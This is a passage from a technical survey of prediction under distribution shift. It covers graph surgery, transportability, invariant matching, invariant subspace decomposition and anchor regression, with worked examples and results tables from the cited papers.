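In the first section's example of label shift, a shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. Graph surgery keeps only P(shadow given pneumonia) and normalises it, which gives a patient with the shadow a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 probability of pneumonia. The true probabilities in that example were 0.31 and 0.63, so the stable prediction is too high in both cases.

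The normalisation in step 5 causes the error, because it treats pneumonia and its absence as equally likely before we see the X-ray. The result is useful for comparing how well the two diagnoses explain the image, but not as a probability. In the aspirin example, an unstable target mechanism would change the prediction from 0.36 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

If the target has no observed effects, intervening on it leaves no observed variables that can predict it. Graph surgery therefore fails in the example of radiologists with different thresholds, where the diagnosis is the last variable in the graph.

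### Three levels of stable distributions

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy et al.) arranges stable distributions in three levels by how precisely they can remove unstable arrows from the graph.

| Level | Distribution | How it removes an unstable arrow | What estimation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional | Blocks whole paths, often including stable ones | Training data |
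| 2 | Interventional | Deletes all arrows into a variable | A graph that makes the distribution identifiable |
| 3 | Counterfactual | Can delete a single arrow | Identifiability and assumptions about the form of the equations |

The levels are nested. The argument about feature selection shows that every stable conditional distribution is also a stable interventional one. An interventional distribution is a special case of a counterfactual one, the case in which the variable takes its new value for all of its effects at once. If no stable distribution exists at level 3, none exists at the lower levels, but one may still exist at level 2 or 3 when none exists at level 1.

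Even at level 2, a stable distribution can exist without our being able to estimate it. Take the earlier equations X2 = −H + noise and Y = X2 + 3H + noise, with H unobserved and the noise in X2 varying between environments. Under do(X2), the mean of Y rises by 1 when X2 rises by 1, in every environment. But in the first environment, the regression slope is −0.5. A model without a hidden cause, in which raising X2 by 1 lowers Y by 0.5, could produce exactly the same normal distribution of X2 and Y. P(Y given do(X2)) is therefore not identifiable from the training distribution, and surgery fails.

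A level 3 predictor can also be hard to calculate, because it may require the value of Y that it is meant to predict. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a graph in which Y affects Z through an unstable arrow, and Y and Z also share a hidden cause. Intervening on Z deletes both connections. Replacing Z with the value it would have had if Y were 0 deletes only the unstable one, so it keeps the stable information from the hidden cause. If the relation is linear and Y affects Z with coefficient λ, this counterfactual value is Z − λY. Calculating it for a new case requires both Y and the new environment's λ.

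The calculation is easier when the effect to subtract is stable and comes from an observed covariate. Suppose X = λY + noise, where λ is unstable, and Z = Y + bX + noise, where b is fixed. Then Z − bX equals Y plus noise and no longer depends on λ. Once we have estimated b, we can use Z − bX to predict Y in a new environment. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that in linear models with normal noise and zero means, a stable predictor has the same squared error in every environment. In the binary aspirin example the error can vary, because pain may be more informative for patients who take aspirin than for others.

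### Simulations and bicycle rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested surgery on a linear version of the aspirin graph. In each of 500 runs, they trained surgery on 1,000 cases from one environment, and least squares and the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues on 10,000 cases from ten environments. They then tested all three in 100 new environments where the effect of smoking on aspirin use ranged from −100 to 100.

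Least squares did best near the training environments, but its error grew quickly beyond them. Surgery was the only consistently stable method. The subset search should have chosen the empty set, but it chose every covariate in 70% of runs. Its low scores are therefore partly due to failures of its statistical tests, not just the limits of feature selection.

In a second experiment, the effect of smoking on lung cancer varied instead, so the target's mechanism was unstable. Surgery was again the only consistently stable method. But the flat weighting from step 5 can make the error large, even though it is stable. In this linear model, surgery subtracts the effect of aspirin from pain and divides the result by the effect of cancer on pain. If that effect is 0.1, the squared error is 100 times the noise variance of pain, and predicting the mean of T could be much more accurate.

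In both experiments the method was given the correct graph, so they show what surgery can do when its main assumption holds. The bicycle data are a harder test, because nobody knows their true graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed the graph described in the previous section, in which temperature, humidity and wind speed are mutable. Under that graph, the full interventional distribution is identifiable. The resulting predictor takes the expected number of rentals given all four weather covariates and averages it over temperature, using the distribution of temperature given humidity and wind speed.

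The table gives squared errors for each season, with anchor regression, the method for shifts of limited size, as a further comparison.

| Season predicted | Least squares, 2011 | Anchor, 2011 | Surgery, 2011 | Least squares, 2012 | Anchor, 2012 | Surgery, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
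| 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and did clearly worse than least squares in two, the first and third seasons of 2012. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that it tends to do better where least squares has a high error, and attribute this to stability. The exception is the hardest case, where surgery's error of 54.8 is the highest of any method in any season. Its average error over the eight cases is 34.7, compared with 33.9 for least squares and 33.5 for anchor regression.

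This is weak support for a method meant to protect against bad cases. The graph may be wrong, the linear models used for its components may fit poorly, or the seasons may differ too little for stability to help. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### How much depends on the graph

A missing arrow in the diagram can make the predictor unstable. Suppose staff at a new hospital ask about pain more insistently, so that 30% of aspirin users without cancer report it instead of 10%. The correct interventional probability there is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.27) = 0.16, but the trained predictor still gives 0.36. Data from one hospital could not have revealed the missing arrow. With several training hospitals, one could at least test whether P(T) and P(C given T, A) are the same in all of them.

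When the graph is unknown, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest learning a class of possible graphs from data and checking how much the solution varies across them. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to a related problem, finding covariates that allow a treatment effect estimated in one population to carry over to another. The method does not need a known graph, but it still searches for a set of covariates that separates the outcome from the differences between populations, and such a set may not exist.

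Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, call a representation transportable if the training distributions and the selection diagrams determine the mean of the target given that representation in the new environment. They prove that, under stated assumptions, invariance across the training environments is a sound and complete criterion for transportability when the graph is unavailable. A predictor therefore needs the graph to go beyond invariance. With neither a graph nor an invariant representation, there is no guarantee of this kind.

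### The two-cause example

In the two-cause example, surgery finds no stable predictor even though we know the graph exactly. Step 2 removes the unobserved C1 from the graph and transfers its selection arrow to its two effects, X and Y, so both become mutable.

Intervening on X cuts its connection to C1, so X can no longer serve as a proxy for C1. Given C2 and do(X), the mean of Y is C2 + m, which still changes between environments. Surgery must therefore intervene on Y too. But Y has no effects in the graph, so no information about Y remains and the procedure fails. By the completeness theorem, no other conditioning set would have helped.

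Counterfactual versions of the covariates do not help either. Removing the effect of C2 from X leaves X + C2, which is C1 plus noise. The path from the environment through C1 to Y stays open, and closing it would require knowing C1.

This failure is consistent with the earlier finding that the predictor 2·C2 + X has the same risk for any distribution of C1. That finding depends on the coefficients in the equations for X and Y, while surgery uses only the arrows in the graph.

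### Combining mechanisms from different environments

Surgery is a search for one distribution that is the same in every environment. Transportability is the more general question of whether we can calculate a quantity in a new environment from data collected in others. This can be possible even if the quantity differs in every environment, as long as we know which mechanisms each training environment shares with the new one.

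Suppose one hospital has the original scanner from the shadow example and a pneumonia prevalence of 10%, while a second has the sharper scanner and a prevalence of 30%. A patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.31 at the first and 0.89 at the second. If we know that a new hospital has the first one's prevalence and the second one's scanner, we can combine the two mechanisms to get 0.68. This is the correct probability at the new hospital, although it differs from the probabilities at the other two.

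Transportability can fail even under pure covariate shift, where P(Y given X) is the same everywhere. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example in which X consists of binary covariates and the representation is the number of covariates equal to 1. The mean of Y given that number need not transport. If the covariates are symptoms, for instance, patients with a single symptom may mostly have a fever at one hospital and a cough at another, and the two symptoms may carry different risks.

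Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, extend the idea to a mechanism that takes different inputs in different environments. The covariates X1, X2 and X3 and the target Y are digits. In the training environment, Y is X1 − X2 plus noise, modulo 10. In the new environment, it is X3 − X2 plus the same kind of noise, modulo 10. The noise is 0 with probability 0.91.

They state that no subset of the covariates gives an invariant conditional distribution of Y. This is true only if the digits are unevenly distributed or dependent. If they were independent and uniform, P(Y) would be uniform in both environments, so the empty set would be invariant, though useless for prediction. In either case, someone who knows the causes of Y in each environment can learn noisy subtraction from the training data and then use X3 in place of X1. This predictor is right 91% of the time without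 any data from the new environment.

If the graph is unknown, a few labelled cases from the new environment can replace it. The paper's algorithm builds candidate predictors from the mechanisms in the training data and keeps the one that does best on the labelled cases. The digit example has only six ordered pairs of covariates to try, so a few cases would usually be enough. A more complicated target, such as a greatest common divisor computed from maximum, minimum and subtraction, may require a chain of mechanisms, and longer chains need more labelled cases. If no training mechanism matches, the training data do not speed up learning. The main theory also assumes no hidden common causes, which excludes the two-cause example.

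### Bounding the risk when the answer is not identifiable

When the graph and data do not determine a predictor's risk in the new environment, they may still bound it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the predictor's highest risk across all causal models that fit the training data and the selection diagram.

For discrete variables, the search is finite. If X and Y are binary and X affects Y, any mechanism for Y assigns each case one of four responses: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A causal model is a table of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of X and a response. Matching the training data and sharing a mechanism between environments are linear constraints on these tables, and the risk is linear too, so linear programming finds the exact bound. Larger problems are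 handled with neural networks that share weights wherever environments share mechanisms.

The same calculation can be used to train a predictor. The algorithm, causal robust optimisation, finds the environment in which the current predictor does worst, adds data from that environment to a collection, and retrains the predictor to minimise its highest risk over the collection. It repeats these steps until the highest risk stops rising.

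One example shows that the best predictor need not be causal or invariant. Y depends on ten observed binary causes and a hidden variable that also affects W, whose mechanism is unstable. Another covariate, Z, equals Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The ten causes form an invariant set, and predicting from them gives an error of 20% in every environment. Predicting that Y equals Z gives errors of 3%, 5% and 4% in three environments, although the distribution of Y given Z changes between them.

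Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 5% for this predictor. The true value is 10%, because a new environment could make W almost always the opposite of Y, and Z would then be wrong whenever it copies W. The predictor still beats the causal one, but the gap shows that an error bound from an imperfect search can be too low.

On Colored MNIST, where the diagram marked the mechanism of colour as unstable, they estimated worst-case errors of 95% for ERM, 65% for IRM and 25% for causal robust optimisation. A classifier trained on grey images also had an error of 25%. They point out that the comparison is uneven, because only their method used the diagram.

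In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim replace the detailed diagram with the structure of their moral-questions example, which is similar to the two-cause example. The mix of hidden types varies between environments, but each type's answers do not. The training data determine the overall prediction, but they don't determine how likely each type is given the covariates or how each type answers. An adversary looks for values of these two factors that fit the training data, then changes the type probabilities to construct a difficult new environment. The learner then retrains on the environments constructed so far.

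They tested the method on three image benchmarks and chose its settings by accuracy in the training environments.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | V-REx | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed in the test | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 76.0% |
| PACS, average over four image styles | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| OfficeHome, average over four image styles | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 69.3% |

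IRM and V-REx score far lower on Colored MNIST than in the comparison by Krueger and colleagues, probably because this way of choosing settings favours models that use colour. The new method's large advantage on this task is impressive, but the task matches its assumptions by design. On PACS, the method does slightly worse than ERM. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that drawing style partly determines how people categorise a picture, so the label's mechanism changes too.

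The method's guarantee also requires that changing the hidden factor in a training example's representation always gives a representation that can occur in the new environment, and vice versa. The paper calls this assumption closure and acknowledges that it can't be tested without data from the new environment. It also proves that if closure holds only approximately, the best achievable worst-case risk rises at most in proportion to the violation.

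In the two-cause example, the graph alone gives no useful bound on the squared error. In the new environment, C1 may take values that almost never occur in training, and the graph does not limit how X and Y respond to such values, so the error could be arbitrarily large. A finite bound requires assumptions about the equations, such as linearity.

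## What can stay constant in a linear model when every conditional distribution changes?

In the two-cause example, the causal graph alone gives neither a stable predictor nor a finite bound on the error. Two methods get further by assuming that the equations are linear, even without knowing the graph. One writes the best prediction as a formula with constant coefficients, although we must re-estimate one of its inputs in each environment. The other splits the regression coefficients into a part that stays constant and a part that we can update with a few recent labels.

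### How one regression reveals a change in another

The first method uses the invariant matching property of Du and Xiang, which they developed for environments that change the equation of Y itself. Their example from earlier was

Y = a·X1 + X2 + noise

X3 = Y + X1 + noise,

where a differs between environments. The best prediction of Y is (a − 1)X1/2 + X2/2 + X3/2. In a new environment without labels, we cannot regress Y on the covariates to find the coefficient of X1.

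But a also leaves a trace in X3, because X3 is an effect of Y. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that a regression of X3 on X1 and X2 gives (1 + a)X1 + X2. If E_e denotes a mean in environment e, then

E_e[Y given X1, X2, X3] = E_e[X3 given X1, X2]/2 − X1 + X3/2.

The coefficients 1/2, −1 and 1/2 are the same in every environment. Suppose a is 10 in a new environment and all three covariates equal 1. The regression of X3 gives 12, so the prediction is 1/2 × 12 − 1 + 1/2 = 5.5, which is correct.

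The risk of this predictor is 0.5 for every a. If the training environments have a = 0 and a = 2, ERM returns (−X1 + X2 + 2·X3)/3, whose risk is (5 + (a − 1)²)/9. This risk is 0.67 in both training environments but 9.6 at a = 10.

In earlier sections, Φ had to be the same function in every environment. Here the function depends on the environment, because it includes the regression of X3. The conditional distribution of Y given the covariates and this extra feature is the same in every environment. The proof that the two-cause example has no invariant representation assumes a fixed Φ, so it does not rule out this kind of relation.

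Only some regressions between covariates give a formula with constant coefficients. The regression of X2 on X1 and X3 also gives one. The regression of X1 on X2 and X3 does not, because its coefficients are ±(a + 1)/((a + 1)² + 2), while the best prediction of Y is linear in a.

### When a matching relation exists

Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, explain the general case through the mean of Y given its direct causes, which is a·X1 + X2 in the example. Both regressions depend on a only through this quantity:

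E_e[Y given X1, X2, X3] = (a·X1 + X2)/2 + (X3 − X1)/2

E_e[X3 given X1, X2] = (a·X1 + X2) + X1.

Eliminating a·X1 + X2 from the two equations gives the matching relation. When environments change only the coefficients and the mean of the noise in Y's equation, the following conditions are enough, except at special parameter values:

- At least one covariate is an effect of Y. Otherwise the covariates carry no information about how Y's equation has changed.
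- The extra regression predicts a covariate whose own direct effect on Y, if any, is constant. Its inputs include every cause whose effect on Y changes.
- The regression of Y also includes every cause whose effect changes.
- The extra regression differs between at least two training environments. In a single environment, its prediction is just a linear combination of the other covariates, so the data cannot determine its coefficient.

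Environments may also change the covariates' equations, as long as some effect of Y keeps its equation and is not downstream of another effect of Y whose equation changes. The regressions then leave out the effects of Y whose equations change and everything downstream of them.

A change in the noise variance of Y does more damage. If that variance is v, the best prediction in the example gives X3 a weight of v/(v + 1), which the regression of X3 on X1 and X2 does not reveal. A weaker relation survives:

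E_e[Y given X1, X2] = E_e[X3 given X1, X2] − X1.

Its risk is v, compared with v/(v + 1) for the best prediction from all three covariates. The conditional distribution of Y is no longer invariant either, because its variance is v.

### Finding the relation without a graph

Du and Xiang search over combinations of a covariate Xk, a set R of predictors for Xk, and a set S of predictors for Y.

1. In each training environment, regress Y on S and Xk on R.
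2. Pool the environments and regress the fitted values of Y on S and the fitted values of Xk.
3. Keep the combinations for which this second regression fits almost perfectly and the error in predicting Y is low.
4. In the new environment, regress Xk on R, apply the constant coefficients from training, and average the predictions of all the combinations kept.

Low error has to be a separate requirement in step 3. If S is unrelated to Y and R is unrelated to Xk, both regressions are flat everywhere and match perfectly, but they predict nothing.

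Step 4 needs no labels because the regression of Xk on R involves only covariates. It needs a batch of cases from the new environment, since one case is not enough to estimate how Xk depends on R. Unlabelled covariates cannot in general reveal a change in P(Y given X), but here the linear model links P(Y given X) to the distribution of the covariates. Du and Xiang prove that, for correctly chosen combinations, the excess error shrinks with the square roots of two sample sizes, that of the smallest training environment and that of the unlabelled batch.

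The search becomes impractical with many covariates, since 15 covariates give about 143 million combinations. For the case where only Y's equation changes, Du and Xiang (2023) replace the search with a single regression in *Generalized Invariant Matching Property via LASSO*. They add the prediction from every candidate regression between covariates as a feature, which gives 1,016 extra features for eight covariates, and use a Lasso penalty to set most of their coefficients to zero. The fitted regression can combine several matching relations, because a weighted average of relations with constant coefficients also has constant coefficients.

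### Matching in the two-cause example

In the two-cause example, the best prediction from C2 and X is (3·C2 + X + m)/2. The unknown m also appears in the regression of X on C2, which gives m − C2. Substituting for m gives

E_e[Y given C2, X] = 2·C2 + X/2 + E_e[X given C2]/2.

The coefficients are constant and the risk is 1.5 for every m, whereas the V-REx solution, 2·C2 + X, has a risk of 2. Estimating the regression of X on C2 from n unlabelled cases adds 1/n on average to the risk on those cases, which is only 0.05 for 20 cases.

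The theorems do not cover this example, because C1 is a hidden common cause of X and Y. We can remove C1 by writing X in terms of Y and C2:

X = Y/2 − 1.5·C2 + m/2 + noise.

In this form, the environment changes the equation for Y's only effect, which violates the conditions. Matching still works because m shifts both equations in a fixed proportion.

Now suppose a new environment also shifts X directly, so that X = C1 − C2 + d + noise. The regression of X on C2 gives m + d − C2, and we cannot separate m from d using the unlabelled data. The best prediction becomes (3·C2 + X + m − d)/2, but the matching formula gives (3·C2 + X + m + d)/2. This is too high by d, which raises the risk to 1.5 + d², or 2.5 at d = 1.

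A change in the variance of C1 does less harm. If that variance is v, the formula's risk is 1.25 + v/4 for any m. The risk of 2·C2 + X remains 2, so matching has the lower risk when v is below 3.

### Simulations and COVID-19 cases

Du and Xiang tested matching on 500 simulated datasets, each with eight covariates, five training environments and five test environments. They changed the coefficients in Y's equation by up to 2 in the training environments and up to 10 in the test environments. Matching had lower errors than least squares, anchor regression and stabilised regression, which averages over sets of covariates that give Y a constant conditional mean. None of these other methods allows for changes in Y's coefficients, and neither anchor regression nor stabilised regression improved on least squares.

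The search often chose combinations outside the theorem's conditions. On average, 96% of the combinations it kept predicted a suitable covariate and 94% had a suitable S, but only 75% had a suitable R. Averaging the predictions reduced the effect of these mistakes. In Du and Xiang's earlier simulations, matching also had a lower median error than the other three methods when there were only two training environments.

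In another test, they changed every equation except that of one effect of Y, then gradually changed that one too. Mild changes barely changed the median error, but the spread of errors grew rapidly. The calculation with d shows how such errors arise when the method attributes a change in the effect to a change in Y.

The COVID-19 data are a harder test because nobody knows which equations change. Du and Xiang trained on five cities in the western United States and predicted case numbers in eight other cities and counties from 12 features, such as temperature and the number of tests. At the 5% level, stabilised regression found no set of features with a constant conditional mean. The table gives average squared errors, including those for the conditional invariance penalty, which is used to find features whose distribution given Y is constant.

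| Method | Four places with fewer cases | Four places with more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.117 | 0.506 |
| Least squares | 0.168 | 0.554 |
| Stabilised regression | 0.149 | 0.523 |
| Conditional invariance penalty | 0.107 | 0.624 |

Matching had the lowest average error over all eight places, but it beat least squares in only five. Its advantage in the first group comes from New York County, where its error was 0.16, compared with 0.41 for least squares. Without that county, least squares would have had the lower average in the group. Eight places are too few to establish that matching works on such data.

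### Splitting the coefficients

Matching needs a covariate that reveals how Y's equation has changed. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) does not use one. It studies a linear relation whose coefficients change over time, and looks for directions in covariate space along which the coefficients stay constant.

Take two covariates and suppose that

Y = (2 + b)·X1 + (2 − b)·X2 + noise,

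where b changes over time. Both coefficients change, but we can rewrite the equation as

Y = 2·(X1 + X2) + b·(X1 − X2) + noise.

The coefficient of the sum is always 2. Suppose also that X1 and X2 have equal variances at any given time, though this variance and their correlation may change. The sum and the difference are then always uncorrelated, so a regression of Y on the sum alone gives a coefficient of 2 whatever b is. We can therefore estimate this coefficient from the whole history, including periods with very different values of b.

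In general, Invariant Subspace Decomposition writes the coefficient vector at time t as

γ_t = β + δ_t.

The constant part β lies in an invariant subspace, which is the direction of the sum in the example. The time-varying part δ_t lies in a residual subspace orthogonal to the invariant one. The covariates' components in the two subspaces must be uncorrelated at all times.

### Joint block diagonalisation

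With many covariates, we do not know in advance which combinations to use, but we can find candidates from the covariance matrices of the covariates at different times. Joint block diagonalisation looks for one rotation of the axes that makes all these matrices block diagonal, with the same block structure. Directions in different blocks are then uncorrelated at every time, while directions within a block may still be correlated.

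Lazzaretto and colleagues estimate the covariance matrices and regression coefficients in successive time windows and find the blocks. They then check whether each block's coefficient vector is constant over time. The blocks with constant coefficients form the invariant subspace, and the rest form the residual subspace. Finally, they estimate β by regressing on the blocks with constant coefficients, using all the historical data.

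The rotation is not always unique. If X1 and X2 had always been uncorrelated with equal variances, any two perpendicular directions would be uncorrelated. The covariances would then be no basis for choosing the sum and the difference over X1 and X2, whose coefficients both change. Variation in the covariances usually removes this ambiguity, so shifts in the covariates can help the method. Using the result for prediction also requires the two subspaces to stay uncorrelated in future and β to remain constant.

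### Predicting with no new labels

Without recent labels, the method predicts from β alone. Lazzaretto and colleagues call this the zero-shot task. They measure success by explained variance, which is how much the variance of Y falls when we subtract the prediction from Y. A negative value means the predictor does worse than the best constant.

Suppose b averaged 3 in the past, so a pooled regression gives coefficients of 5 and −1. In a new period, b is −3, and X1 and X2 are uncorrelated with variance 1. Apart from the noise in Y, the pooled regression has a squared error of 72, while predicting the mean has an error of 26. The constant part, 2·(X1 + X2), has an error of 18. It explains only 8 of the 26 units of variance, but it never does worse than predicting the mean.

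Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that β maximises the worst-case explained variance if δ_t can be any vector in the residual subspace. A nonzero weight on a residual direction could cause a large loss, because the true coefficient in that direction may have the opposite sign.

The method was tested on a light tunnel, a physical device built for evaluating causal methods. A sensor measures the infrared light from a main source and two LEDs. The main source shines through two polarisers whose angle changes, while the LEDs bypass them. The method was given the brightness of the three sources but not the angle. The table gives the share of variance explained in 7,000 historical observations and in 1,000 later ones with a different range of angles. Maximin maximises the lowest explained variance over the historical period.

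| Predictor | Historical data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part, β | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin | 0.477 | −2.194 |

In the later data, only the constant part predicted Y better than a single fixed value would. The error variance of least squares was almost 12 times the variance of Y. But the constant part explained only 6% of the variance, so its main benefit was avoiding errors as large as those of least squares. The method also found one invariant direction instead of the two expected from the LEDs, probably because one LED's brightness happened to be correlated with that of the main source.

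### Adapting with a few labels

If some recent labels are available, the method subtracts β's predictions from those labels and regresses the remainder on the residual directions. This requires estimating fewer coefficients than a new regression on all the covariates.

Let p be the number of covariates, r the dimension of the residual subspace, n the number of historical cases and k the number of recent labelled cases. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that, when the subspaces are known, the squared error in estimating the mean of Y is at most of order

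(p − r)/n + r/k.

Without the historical data, no method can guarantee an error below p/k times the noise variance. In the simulations, p is 10, r is 3, n is 6,000 and the noise variance is 0.64. With 20 recent labels (k = 20), this limit is 0.32, and the formula for the split model, with its constants set to 1, gives about 0.10.

The same pattern appeared in simulations where the subspaces also had to be estimated. With 15 or 20 recent labels, the split model had clearly lower errors than least squares, and the errors became comparable as the number of labels rose towards 100. In the light tunnel, the split model improved only slightly on least squares when both used the last eight observations. The theory predicts a small gain there, since only one of the three dimensions was invariant.

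The method's main weakness is estimating the subspaces. With too little historical data, it can misclassify a changing direction as constant. The guarantee assumes the subspaces are known, so it does not cover this error.

In the two-cause example, the split is simple because only the intercept of the regression on C2 and X changes. Predicting with the constant slopes alone has risk 1.5 + m²/4, which is higher than ERM's risk of 1.53 + 0.14m² once |m| exceeds about 0.5. This does not contradict the worst-case theorem, because a constant error in the predictions does not affect explained variance. Estimating the intercept from k labels in the new environment brings the average risk to 1.5 + 1.5/k.

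The labels also correct for a direct shift of X by d, which defeats the matching formula.

| Predictor | Data from the new environment | Risk without a shift in X | Risk when X shifts by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 1.53 + 0.14m² | 1.53 + (0.375m − 0.625d)² |
| 2·C2 + X | None | 2 | 2 + d² |
| Matching formula | Many unlabelled cases | 1.5 | 1.5 + d² |
| Constant slopes, new intercept | k labelled cases | 1.5 + 1.5/k | 1.5 + 1.5/k |

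With four labels, the last predictor already has a lower average risk than 2·C2 + X. Matching is slightly better still if X has not shifted, but we can only check this with labels.

### Non-normal and non-linear data

Neither method's basic calculation needs normal data, because linear regression coefficients depend only on means, variances and covariances. In the two-cause example, the matching formula has risk 1.5 for any distribution of C1 with variance 1. But if C1 is not normal, a non-linear predictor may do better. When the matching conditions hold, Du and Xiang suggest fitting a non-linear regression of Y on the covariates and the extra feature, since the distribution of Y given these is still invariant.

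In Invariant Subspace Decomposition, a constant regression coefficient does not guarantee a constant conditional mean. If X1 and X2 are jointly normal with mean 0, the mean of Y given their sum is always twice the sum. Otherwise, X1 − X2 can depend on the sum while being uncorrelated with it, and the mean of Y given the sum may then change with b even though the regression coefficient is still 2.

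Non-linear relations are harder to handle because a fixed mechanism can look like a changing coefficient. Suppose Y = X² + noise at all times, and X is normal with variance 1 and a changing mean μ. The best linear predictor then has slope 2μ, which changes over time. Lazzaretto and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work.

Matching can tolerate mild violations of its assumptions. Du and Xiang replaced Y with its signed square root in one simulation and added measurement error with variance 2.5 to the variables in another. In both, the Lasso version had lower errors than the original search, perhaps because it can combine several relations that hold only approximately. Its advantage can disappear when the relation is more strongly curved, and every version did worse with more measurement error.

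### Extensions to decisions and other kinds of shift

*Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2026) applies the split to linear bandits. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. With p features, the regret of standard algorithms grows like p√T over T rounds. If the history is much longer than T and the reward coefficients stay fixed during those rounds, the split reduces this to r√T, up to logarithmic factors.

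In their simulations with r fixed at 2, the regret of LinUCB, a standard algorithm, grew linearly with p as p rose from 3 to 10, while the new algorithm's regret stayed about the same. The new algorithm used the true subspaces in these runs. In another simulation, with r = 3 and p = 10, it had to estimate them from historical observations, and its regret was lower than LinUCB's with as few as 1,000 of these observations.

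Lazzaretto and colleagues also point out that treating a constant direction as changing leaves some of the historical data unused but does not bias the predictions. The opposite mistake makes the algorithm use an outdated average, and the loss grows with the difference between that average and the current coefficient, so it is safer to treat a direction as changing when in doubt.

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, reach a similar conclusion for linear models in which Y causes the covariates. They restrict how the environment can change the data-generating process, instead of assuming that some regression coefficients are constant. For example, the environment may change only a few of the effects of Y on the covariates. They prove that the number of labels needed from the new environment depends on the dimension of the change, not the number of covariates. If the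 kind of change is unknown, their algorithm fine-tunes a predictor for each candidate kind and uses a small labelled validation set to choose between them. The number of additional labels needed for this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

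## What is the best single predictor when shifts are limited in size?

In the two-cause example, 2·C2 + X has the same risk for every m, but ERM has a lower risk as long as m stays near its training values. Someone who expects moderate shifts may want a predictor between the two. One way to find it is to drop exact invariance, specify a class of environments that might occur, and choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that class.

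The best predictor depends on the class of distributions it must handle. Among linear predictors, least squares is best if the class contains only the training distribution, and the causal coefficients are best if it contains arbitrarily strong interventions on the covariates and nothing else changes. A common choice between these extremes is the set of all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, object that such a set ignores the direction of shifts. If real shifts all go in one direction, a set large enough to include them also includes equally distant shifts in every other direction, and guarding against those reduces accuracy. The methods below instead infer the likely directions from the differences between training environments.

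### What stability costs

The bicycle data show the trade-off between stability and accuracy. In new seasons, the random forests that used only humidity and wind speed had a higher average error than those that used all four weather covariates (58 against 51), but a much narrower range of errors (35 against 105). The two-covariate forests were also slightly less accurate in the season used for training, where Subbaswamy and colleagues report a median error of 41, against 37 for the four-covariate forests.

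The earlier linear example from the same paper, with X = λY + noise and Z = Y + bX + noise, shows why a stable predictor can have higher error when shifts are limited. Only λ is unstable. If Y and the noise terms have variance 1, the best stable predictor is (Z − bX)/2, and its error is 0.5 for every λ. A least-squares predictor trained at λ = 5 also uses the dependence of X on Y, and its error at that λ is 0.04. It beats the stable predictor when λ is between about 1.5 and 8.9, but at λ = −5 its error is 3.6.

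The stable predictor's error is furthest above the best achievable error when the unstable relation is strong. At λ = 0 no predictor could do better, but when λ is large, someone who knew its value could predict Y almost perfectly. Subbaswamy and colleagues also drew λ from normal distributions centred on its training value. When the standard deviation was below 3.1, the unstable predictor was closer on average to the best achievable error than the stable one, but its highest error was worse than the stable predictor's for every distribution they tried.

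### How anchor regression works

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method that lets the user choose a point between these extremes. An anchor is a variable that shifts the rest of the system but that nothing in the system affects. In the simplest case it is the environment label. For a linear predictor f, and data centred so that the pooled means are zero, anchor regression minimises

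W(f) + γ · B(f).

W is the average variance of the residual Y − f within environments, and B is the average across environments of the squared mean residual. With γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary squared error, so the method reduces to least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalises predictors that are too high on average in some environments and too low in others.

The calculation takes three steps:

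1. Compute the mean of each variable in each environment.
2. Multiply these means by √γ, leaving each case's deviation from its environment's mean unchanged.
3. Run least squares on the altered data.

With γ = 100, the environments m = −1, 0 and 1 become m = −10, 0 and 10. Anchor regression therefore returns 1.985·C2 + 0.985·X, the same predictor that ERM found earlier when the training environments were that far apart.

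The guarantee assumes a linear structural causal model in which environments add a shift to some of the variables. Anchor regression then minimises the worst-case risk over all shifts v that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ · (average of vvᵀ over the training environments).

The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction, given by weights w, the square of w·v is at most γ times its training average. New shifts can thus be up to √γ times as large as typical training shifts, but only in directions in which the training environments also differ.

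The proof starts from the residual of a linear predictor, which in a linear system is a weighted sum of the noise terms and the shift, with weights that depend on the predictor. The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of the shift, so the risk is W(f) + (w·v)². The average of (w·v)² over the training environments is B(f), and its highest value over the class is γ · B(f). The worst-case risk is therefore W(f) + γ · B(f), which is the loss that anchor regression minimises.

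This also explains why the guarantee holds despite hidden confounding. A hidden common cause is one more variable in the linear system. It affects the weights w and the value of W(f), but neither depends on the environment, and we can estimate W(f) and B(f) from the training data without knowing the causal coefficients. The guarantee holds even if the environment shifts the hidden variable or Y itself, although anchor regression generally cannot recover the causal coefficients in those cases.

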